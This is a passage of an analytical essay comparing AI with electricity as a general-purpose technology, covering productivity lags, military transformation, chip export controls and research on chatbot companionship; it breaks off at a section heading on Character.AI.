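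For AI, they found small but growing effects. In an early draft, they calculated that $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017 would have been enough to explain why GDP was growing more slowly than before the 2008 financial crisis. Firms' recorded investment in AI was then $26 billion to $39 billion a year, so each recorded dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms were spending much less on AI.

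### A J-curve or a disappointment?

Supporters of a technology that has disappointed can use the J-curve to explain away weak productivity figures as a sign of investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival view, which they associate with the economist Robert Gordon, that the promise of the new technology is unfounded. Productivity statistics look much the same in the early years of a J-curve as they do when a technology fails, so other evidence is needed to tell the two apart.

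If there is a J-curve, firms should be moving staff into redesign and training, because hidden investment takes people and time. A company that buys AI subscriptions and changes nothing else is making hardly any hidden investment, so the J-curve doesn't explain its flat productivity.

Researchers could also compare firms that have reorganised around AI with firms that have only bought it. When factories adopted electricity, those that kept their shafts gained little, while those that rearranged their machines gained a lot. A similar gap among firms using AI would be good evidence for a J-curve. But well-managed firms are more likely to reorganise, so it would be better to follow the same firms over time.

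The formula also implies that recorded productivity growth understates true growth only while hidden investment is growing faster than the stock of hidden capital. If firms' spending on reorganisation levelled off and productivity growth was still poor several years later, the J-curve would be a bad explanation for it.

Share prices are weaker evidence, even though the published estimates depend on them. A firm's share price may be high not because its procedures are useful but because it faces little competition or because investors are wrong about a technology, which can last for years.

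### Will AI's lag be shorter?

Electric motors took about forty years to produce a surge in productivity. There are good reasons to expect AI to be faster. A firm can use AI without waiting for a building to wear out, because the software arrives over the internet and runs on computers the firm already owns. If AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, firms have already made many of the slow investments, such as digitizing their records.

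AI can also help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a firm's old systems or draft a training course for the staff, whereas a motor couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan. Good AI is also easier to multiply than good workers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, points out that human expertise is in fixed supply, while a firm can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. The copies can also pass each other everything they have done so far, whereas people lose a lot when they hand over work.

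The gains might come suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, where AI can take over several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose an insurer handles claims in five steps and AI can do all but the third. Someone still has to pick up each file halfway, understand it, and hand it back. Once AI can do the third step too, nobody has to do that step or either handover. A small improvement in AI can therefore produce a large gain in productivity, after years in which bigger improvements produced little.

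Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its economic and social effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate invention (new AI methods) from innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use those products), and they argue that each has its own speed limit, so fast invention needn't mean fast adoption. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new business models.

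Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold this view after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would remove these limits as technological determinism, and they also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

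Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to ask whether testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Many people don't ask this, either because they expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything anyway or because they assume trials will keep progress slow. Kapoor and colleagues' position is less of a forecast than it first appears, because the length of the delay depends partly on what regulators and managers decide.

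How long productivity lags depends heavily on whether AI can do the reorganising. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Redesigning a company is also very open-ended, and it may take a year to find out whether the new design works. If the gap persists, AI will speed up the coding and paperwork of adoption more than the decisions. Even a perfect plan might not reduce internal opposition much, since a manager whose department it abolishes will probably still object.

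But existing firms don't have to change if new ones can replace them. The Keating Wheel Company didn't have to persuade anyone to tear down an old factory, because it was building a new one. Start-ups designed around AI could likewise take customers from older firms that are slow to reorganise. This would do less to change hospitals, schools and government offices, because newcomers often can't simply set up nearby and charge less.

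### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg offer a different reason why AI has changed the economy so little. In their model, AI has to improve in both competence and coordination, and so far it has mostly improved in competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

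In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low whenever either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would therefore beat any one of these people but lose to the team, and benchmarks that test one AI against one person would not show that loss.

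Competence raises output per worker in the same proportion at every size of firm. Coordination changes the best size itself:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

At the specialists' coordination score of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is 57. At a score of 1 there is no longer a best size. Above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, so if demand is large enough, one giant AI firm takes over the market. In the model, no improvement in AI's coding or writing would have this effect.

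How people lose their jobs also depends on which AI ability improves. In one scenario, AI slowly gets better at tasks inside firms that employ both people and AI, and the number of human specialists falls to zero. In another, AI's task skills stay the same but its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed entirely by AI become cheaper than firms staffed by people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. This happens well before coordination reaches the threshold of 1, so a long period of stable employment would not be much reassurance.

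Imas and colleagues think today's AI is still fairly poor at coordination. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because the agents lost information in handovers or worked at cross purposes. Those tests date from 2025, so newer systems may do better. But in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still credited coordination among agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and said agents trained together tend to end up working separately.

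They admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc and describe their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. Their model also compares economies that have already finished adjusting, which leaves out the years a real firm might need to reorganise. So it can't be used to work out how much of the present lag comes from AI's weakness at coordination and how much from slow managers.

If people and organisations are the main obstacle, better models will shorten the lag only a little, and productivity should rise gradually as more firms reorganise. If the main obstacle is AI's poor coordination, the lag could end soon after a technical advance, without much warning in the employment figures. Imas expects the effects to show up in wages first. In the paper's example, AI that merely matches the average person's abilities cuts specialists' wages by 30%, although everyone still has a job.

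## How does a broad technology change national security?

Ding and Dafoe argue that a broad technology changes armed forces in much the same way as it changes industry. They treat the branches of a military as separate industries, each of which has to find its own uses for the technology. They look at military effectiveness instead of productivity, meaning how well a force turns its resources into fighting power. This is harder to measure than productivity, because armies have no sales figures and may go decades without fighting an enemy strong enough to test them.

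They call the result a general-purpose military transformation and expect it to have three features:

- The technology has many military uses, and its effect is the sum of all of them. A computer can break an enemy code, but it can also add up a unit's budget.
- It makes civilian industry more productive, so the country can produce more and better weapons.
- The largest effects come decades late, because each branch needs new equipment, skills and organisation.

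Ding and Dafoe expect a broad technology to bring the biggest gains to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. A broad technology has far more civilian uses than military ones, so most of the engineers, money and new ideas are in civilian industry. A strong civilian industry matters less for a narrow technology such as nuclear weapons, which a country can maintain without much of a civilian nuclear industry.

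### Searchlights, codes and death rays

Ding and Dafoe draw their evidence from the military use of electricity. In the war of 1870, the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise its army quickly, and the French used searchlights to reveal the Prussian troops besieging Paris. At sea, electrical instruments let officers in a central station calculate a target's range and fire all the big guns with a single trigger. About half of the British battle fleet could do this by 1914, and accurate long-range fire was the main advantage of the new dreadnought battleships. Submarines ran on electric batteries under water.

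Communications probably mattered most. Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. In the First World War, the British broke German ciphers and tracked German ships and submarines by their radio signals. They also decoded the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German offer of an alliance with Mexico, which helped bring the United States into the war.

Hardly anyone predicted how electricity would change warfare. Inventors and journalists mostly expected it to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that could kill whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented or built more than 130 devices, was one of the best forecasters of the time, yet he wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry was still worried about rumours of a German death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought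 a death ray unlikely but said that radio might detect aircraft, and his suggestion led to radar.

The delays were long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force had no complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 and took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains didn't want orders from the shore. Ding and Dafoe's other main example of delay, the "electric firing of guns", is less convincing. They trace it from British warships in the 1870s to the electrically powered machine guns of the Vietnam War, which were a very different invention, and any technology with enough descendants will seem to have taken a long time if they are counted this way.

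The indirect effect, through industry, is also hard to measure in this case. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this increase, but they don't separate its effect from that of government orders, and Britain had so few aircraft in 1914 mainly because the government had ordered so few. They also cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

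### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. Russia was a great power before 1914, and other countries thought it was rising fast. But it had few trained electricians and no leading electrical companies, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

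The Russian military tried hard to make up for this by paying for research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. It was very good at a few things, such as electric mines, which Japanese officers came to study in 1877. But when Russia invaded Germany in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Russian signallers lacked the training and equipment to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. At the Battle of Tannenberg, the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

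Russia differed from Britain in many other ways, including being poorer and perhaps having officers who were more suspicious of new technology. So Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which disrupted naval warfare in the same years but had few uses. Russia began the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, the best of which matched foreign designs, and they fought effectively in the Black Sea. If poverty or conservatism explained Russia's poor communications, its submarines should have been just as bad.

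The comparison is clever, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of breadth, partly because submarines themselves depended on electricity. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia relied on Germany for engines, which became a serious weakness once the two countries were at war.

The comparison also doesn't separate breadth from scale. Eighteen submarines need a few hundred skilled sailors, while an army of millions needs many thousands of signallers. A poor country might manage small projects well and large ones badly, whether or not the technology is general-purpose. For example, the Russian army ran badly short of artillery shells in 1915, though shells are a very narrow technology.

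Germany would be a harder test of the theory. German factories adopted electric power about as fast as American ones, so under the theory Germany should have done well in electronic warfare. It did against Russia, but Britain read Germany's codes for much of the war, which suggests that good organisation can matter as much as a strong industry.

Ding and Dafoe describe their study as a first step and accept that one case can't support a general law. They argue convincingly that an army can own electrical equipment, and even excel with some of it, without getting most of the benefits of electrification. Their study can't show how large an advantage civilian industry usually gives, or whether AI will follow the same pattern.

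### Do broad technologies narrow military gaps?

Some political scientists expect broad, general-purpose technologies to help weaker militaries catch up. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, contrasts them with "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which are led by governments and have fixed costs too high for most countries. Private firms lead the development of general-purpose technologies and sell them widely, so he expects them to spread faster and do more to level the balance of power.

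Michael Horowitz made a similar argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Searching drone video, the purpose of the US military's Project Maven, is much the same job for software as labeling holiday photographs. If military AI stays this close to commercial AI, armies around the world can acquire it quickly, and the first countries to get it won't keep their lead for long.

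Horowitz also described the opposite possibility. The most important military uses might come from secret defence research, which is harder to copy, or the computing power might cost so much that only the richest countries could afford it. He also thought that how a military chose to use a technology mattered more than who invented it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used them as floating airfields and changed naval warfare.

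The two sides disagree partly about what it means for a military to have a technology. Horowitz and Drezner mostly ask how fast a military can acquire the tools, while Ding and Dafoe ask how fast it can reorganise around them. If a small country buys drones that recognise tanks, it may quickly become much harder to invade, even if its supply system, intelligence service and training stay the same for another twenty years. The gap between its army and a great power's could narrow in drone warfare and widen in most other respects.

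Ding extended his argument from armies to whole countries in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, while the usual theory is that it rises by dominating a few new industries. Japan, for example, was a leader in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice Japan's rate of computer use between 2000 and 2005.

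In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding called the belief that China was about to overtake the United States in AI an illusion and described China as a "fast follower". On his theory, a fast follower can still do well, because the country that gains most is the one that uses the technology most widely, even if another country invented it.

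The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Historians know that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but a government deciding today whether to fund AI, batteries or biotechnology has to guess which of them will be.

AI also differs from electricity in ways that could help either side of the dispute. Russia mainly lacked skilled people, and AI can do some skilled work itself, which favours Horowitz and Drezner. A country with few programmers can use AI to write and check code, whereas imported dynamos did not train Russian electricians. But running AI on a large scale takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and that favours Ding and Dafoe.

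Politics may also affect how quickly countries adopt a technology. Milner and Solstad studied two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. If that pattern holds, a long period of intense rivalry might make the military delay shorter for AI than it was for electricity.

### Output, talent and chips

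AI can affect national security indirectly, by making a country richer and more productive. The industrial revolution is the most extreme precedent. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

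Europe probably couldn't have dominated so much of the world in 1914 without its factories, but industry doesn't explain all of that dominance. The British East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1760s, before steam power had added much to British output, and colonial rule was itself one reason Indian industry declined.

The route through defence spending is slow. A defence budget that stays at the same share of GDP grows only as fast as the economy, so the resulting change in security would come no earlier than the change in GDP.

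Talent could matter sooner. Ding and Dafoe think a military needs access to many ordinary AI engineers more than it needs a few star researchers, because somebody has to adapt general models to thousands of specific jobs. In the 1890s, Fiske complained that sailors who became good at electrical work usually left the navy for civilian jobs. Armed forces that compete with technology companies for programmers have the same problem.

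Governments are already in conflict over AI chips. US controls first restricted exports of the chips themselves, but Chinese companies could still rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

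The rule could make a real difference to Chinese AI. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But the military effect is much less certain, because an army can run an existing model for years and may need far less computing power than a company training new models for millions of customers. The controls would matter more if Ding is right, because a shortage of chips would also limit how widely Chinese firms and agencies could use AI.

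### Code-breaking in 2026

AI can also affect security directly, through intelligence, cyber operations and the armed forces. In 2018 Horowitz thought military AI had not yet reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. Armies had many projects under way, but most were struggling to move from development to regular use.

By late 2026 there was good official evidence of change in American intelligence and cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) In October 2026 the centre and other agencies published advice on how organisations should prepare for incidents involving such systems. These steps show that an intelligence agency is reorganising around AI, but they are weak evidence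 of whether infantry units or supply depots are doing the same.

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the details. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers. They had planned to do this several years from now but will now do most of it by mid-2027.

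On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. They also called recent AI progress the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the industrial revolution, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The two statements are consistent because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a message that must stay secret for twenty years is already at risk if someone will be able to break its encryption in five.

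It is less clear whether the government tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

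VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If he is right, AI has already changed the relationship between the state and one of its largest industries.

The episode fits part of Ding and Dafoe's theory very well. The NSA, one of the world's most experienced code-breaking organisations, learned about these weaknesses from private companies. A country without such companies would have had to discover them itself, steal them or wait. The episode also resembles the early history of electricity, because public debate about military AI had focused on autonomous weapons, but one of the first urgent problems involved secret messages.

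### Can security change before GDP does?

Electricity affected wars long before it produced a surge in factory productivity:

| Date | Electricity in war | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | The telegraph helps Prussia mobilise | No electric motors until 1883 |
| 1904 | Russia jams Japanese naval radio | Between 5% and 25% of the power driving machinery |
| 1917 | British codebreakers decode the Zimmermann telegram | Around half of the power, but still no surge in productivity |
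| 1920s | Many forces still lack good radio | Productivity surges |
| 1940s | Radar plays a major part in the Second World War | Electric power is standard |

So Ding and Dafoe's long delay applies to the full transformation of a military, and a single use can be decisive much earlier. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, forty years after the breakthroughs in deep learning. They criticised forecasters who expected large effects within ten or twenty years. The events of December 2026 don't refute them, since a few weaknesses in cryptography don't amount to a transformed military. But a government that had used the 2050s as its planning date could have been badly surprised.

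A technology's strategic importance has little to do with its cost. An intelligence agency might spend $3 billion on computing and learn to read a rival's military communications. That spending is only 0.01% of GDP in a $30 trillion economy, but the intelligence could decide a war.

GDP would hardly reflect an intelligence agency's gains in productivity, because statisticians value most government services, including defence and intelligence, at what they cost to provide. If the agency read ten times as many messages on the same budget, its contribution to GDP would stay the same.

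Defending against such a capability could even make the economy look slightly worse. Banks, hospitals and government departments have to find and replace the old cryptography in their systems, and some devices will need new hardware. This takes many hours of skilled work, but their customers get the same services as before.

A state can also change its behaviour before a capability exists. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken widely used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That possibility led the government to issue urgent warnings and, if his report is right, to try to slow the research. Firms also act on expectations, but they rarely have to plan for the worst a competitor might secretly be able to do.

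Unremarkable GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is unimportant for national security. A large effect on national security would also be poor evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, since AI that could break codes but do little else for governments would be a narrow technology, like nuclear weapons. It would be better evidence if AI changed how armed forces handle supply, training, repairs and command. To make those changes, armed forces would probably have to do much of the slow reorganising that firms do.

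## How does a broad technology change social relations?

Officers and managers can order people to work in a new way. Families and friends change their habits more gradually, and usually nobody records when, so a technology's effects on them are harder to work out.

A broad technology can affect social life through work and income, which determine who depends on whom and where people live. It can also change how much time households need for unpaid work such as cooking and washing, or whom people talk to and how. AI could do all of this by taking over someone's job, dealing with a family's paperwork, or keeping a lonely person company. Keeping someone company has no close precedent, because a chatbot can replace the other person in a conversation, whereas a telephone only connects the two people.

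### Factories, farms and offices

Electricity changed what people did for a living. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) compares American counties between 1910 and 1940. Counties with power lines might have been growing faster anyway, so the study uses differences in hydroelectric potential, which made electricity easier to supply in some counties than others. In the average county, the spread of high-voltage lines raised the share of operatives, such as machine workers, by 3.5 percentage points and cut the share of farmers by 2.9 points.

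When electricity reached farms, it had nearly the opposite effect. The share of American farm households with electricity rose from under 10% in 1930 to almost 100% in 1960. Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, found that this increased both agricultural employment and the farm population in the short run. So knowing only that electricity would change where Americans lived would not have been enough to predict whether the rural population would grow or shrink.

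Electricity also created jobs for educated women. Vidart (2024) estimates in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that these jobs account for a quarter of the rise in American women's labour-force participation between 1880 and 1940. The estimate comes from a model, though newly digitised records of early electrification support the mechanism.

### Did washing machines free women to work?

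The best-known argument about electricity's effect on women concerns time spent on housework rather than jobs. In 1890 only 24% of American houses had running water, and the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal around the home each year. In a 1940s government study of farm wives, a Mrs Verett took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electrical equipment. Her ironing time fell from four and a half hours to under two.

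Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, asked whether savings like these could explain why the share of married American women working for pay rose from about 5% in 1900 to about half in 1980. In their model, each household decides when to buy appliances and whether the wife should take a job. They simulated a fall in appliance prices and a rise in women's pay from 48% to 59% of men's, first separately and then together.

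| What changes in the model | Married women in paid work in the long run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Women's relative pay rises | 10% |
| Appliances become cheap | 28% |
| Both | 51% |

The two changes together add 13 points more than the sum of their separate effects, because cutting housework from 58 hours a week to 18 lets a woman act on a better wage offer that she could otherwise do little about.

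These results come from a simulation, and the fall from 58 hours to 18 is one of its inputs. In her history of housework, Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) rejected the idea behind that input, arguing that modern women spent as much time on housework as women in colonial America had. The new machines mostly replaced work by men, children and servants, and standards of cleanliness rose. For example, a family with a gas stove no longer needs a son to chop wood, but somebody still has to cook, and the family may now expect a hot meal every night.

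Later estimates fall between these positions. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey found that women of prime working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900. By 2005, they did another 12 hours less, while men did 13 hours more than in 1900. If she is right, the larger fall in women's housework came after most homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine.

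Some of that fall probably happened because women had taken jobs. Greenwood and colleagues cite figures showing that in 1976 wives with jobs did about 20 hours of housework a week and wives without jobs did 34, although both groups could buy the same appliances. A woman who starts a job may leave more cleaning undone. A second income also makes it easier to afford a dishwasher, so appliances and women's jobs would tend to appear in the same households even if neither caused the other.

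Munro (2025), in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, tested for this problem with Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010. The association between owning a washing machine and women's employment was about as strong as in American data from the 1960s. Munro then repeated the calculation with televisions in place of washing machines and got the same result. Since televisions don't reduce housework, studies that compare owners with non-owners are probably measuring the effect of other differences between households, such as income.

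### Evidence from new power lines

Better evidence comes from places that received electricity for reasons unrelated to women's work. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2010) studies one such place, the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, where the state utility connected hundreds of thousands of homes after apartheid. The utility preferred flat land, where power lines cost less to build, so Dinkelman could use the slope of the land to separate the effect of electricity from the effects of politics and local growth.

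In rural South Africa, women's employment rose by 9.5 percentage points, or about 15,000 women, within five years of electrification. Almost 80% of households in the area had cooked with wood, and women did most of the collecting, which took South Africans an average of two working days a week. Dinkelman found no sign of new rural industry that could explain the jobs. But electricity also let people run small businesses from home, such as hairdressing or charging phones, so saved time doesn't account for the whole increase.

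The South African result hasn't held in every country. *Access to Electricity and Gendered Labor Allocation*, a study of Ethiopia, reviews research from several other countries. Electricity raised women's employment in Nicaragua too, but in India it raised only men's. In Nigeria it brought women no extra hours of paid work, because couples gave priority to the husband's job. Auth's *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact* reports that researchers who extended the grid at random in rural Kenya found no economically meaningful effects after five to 15 months.

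Fifteen months may be much too short to see how a technology changes social relations. Lewis (2014), in *Short-run and Long-run Effects of Household Electrification*, used the construction of more than 1,000 American power plants between 1930 and 1960 to estimate what happened when homes got electricity. Women's employment did not change at first. But teenage daughters attended school more, and later generations of women did better in the labour market, which a study of the mothers alone would have missed.

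Customs also matter. In the 1890s, women's labor force participation was 46% in France and under 20% in the United States, according to the economist Claudia Olivetti's figures in Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked, Often in the Formal Labor Force* (2026). Neither country had electric washing machines, so French women must have combined a great deal of housework with other work, often perhaps on family farms.

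The sewing machine is a useful comparison for AI because people used it both in factories and at home. Ager and Coluccia (2026), in *Liberation Technology?*, studied its spread through 302 towns in Massachusetts and followed about 100,000 women across the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. Girls from poorer families who grew up near a sewing-machine shop were more likely to take jobs and had fewer children. Girls from wealthier families were less likely to work and more likely to marry. Respectable women of the time faced a strong stigma if they worked for pay, so wealthier women seem to have spent the saved hours on their families and on women's clubs, which were larger and more numerous in towns with these shops. (The link with clubs is only a correlation.)

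There is very good evidence that machines made particular chores much quicker, and good evidence that electricity brought some women into paid work in some places. But nobody has shown that appliances caused half of the rise in women's paid work in the United States. As with the sewing machine, an hour saved can lead to more work or less, depending on who saves it. It is just as uncertain what people would do with any time that AI frees.

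### Telephones and televisions

People have expected a lot from new ways of communicating. In *Close and Far*, a talk on personal ties, the sociologist Fischer (2021) recalled an 1881 prediction that the telegraph would create a "kinship of humanity". Later forecasters thought the telephone would abolish loneliness, and that telephones, cars and radio would keep young people on the farm.

Telephone companies at first sold the telephone mainly as a practical tool. In 1909 one manager surveyed his company's calls and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", according to Smithsonian Magazine. He disapproved, but other companies saw that they could make money from conversation. By 1911 a Californian firm was telling farmers' wives that they could not be lonesome with its service.

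Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) covers the American telephone from 1875 to 1940, using company records, advertisements, census data and case studies of three towns in northern California. Reed (2000), in a review of the book, describes its main theme as the idea that customers, rather than engineers or managers, ultimately decided what the telephone was for. Reed questions some of the sampling but thinks the evidence supports the theme overall.

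Fischer's more recent figures suggest that people mostly use such technology to keep up relationships they already value. In-person contact has stayed largely flat while total contact has risen. In the San Francisco area, friends who live more than an hour away are more likely to be emotionally close than nearby friends, presumably because people let the less important distant friendships lapse. These are trends rather than experiments, so they don't rule out that people would have met more often without telephones.

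Television seems to have done more to displace socializing. Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Life?* (2009) studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages but not others. Each extra channel a village could receive led people to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. It reduced the number of social groups in the village by about 7% and attendance at their meetings by about 11%. Villagers with better reception also reported less trust in others.

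The mountains were there long before the transmitters, so this is fairly strong evidence that television caused the decline in meetings. However, Olken found no sign of the damage to village government that people who worry about declining community life might expect, even when he measured corruption in a road-building project.

The telephone and television had different effects on social relations, perhaps because a telephone call needs another person and watching television doesn't. A chatbot lets its user have a conversation, as the telephone does, but like television it doesn't need another person.

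### How much chatbot use is personal?

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of this use has little to do with companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's data to classify a large sample of messages automatically. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, but only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role-play.

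Anthropic found in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) that about 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations involved emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

Surveys give much higher figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

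The survey data and the message data are compatible. If somebody asks a chatbot for 99 recipes and then for advice about a divorce, only 1% of the messages are personal, but a survey would still count that person as seeking personal advice from AI. The ChatGPT and Claude data also leave out apps built for companionship. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so even a 1.9% share comes to roughly 340 million messages a week about relationships or personal reflection.

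These figures show that personal use is common, but they can't show whether it replaces conversations with people, adds to them, or mostly replaces searching the internet.

### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

In one of the largest early experiments, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

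The differences between these groups were mostly small. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but also tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, a finding that attracted more attention. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and the average participant used it for only about five minutes a day.

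In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less warm and eager for friendship, and ran randomised trials with 3,532 people. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time but showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of regular use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

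A chatbot designed for treatment did much better. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 adults who were given a program called Therabot for four weeks with 104 who stayed on a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, a large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look more effective. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety.

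Experiments suggest that a chatbot can relieve depression, and that some designs increase attachment without making people better off. The evidence that chatbots make their users lonelier is still mainly correlational. All three experiments lasted about a month and recruited adults, so they give little idea of what happens to a teenager who talks to an AI companion for years.

### Character.AI

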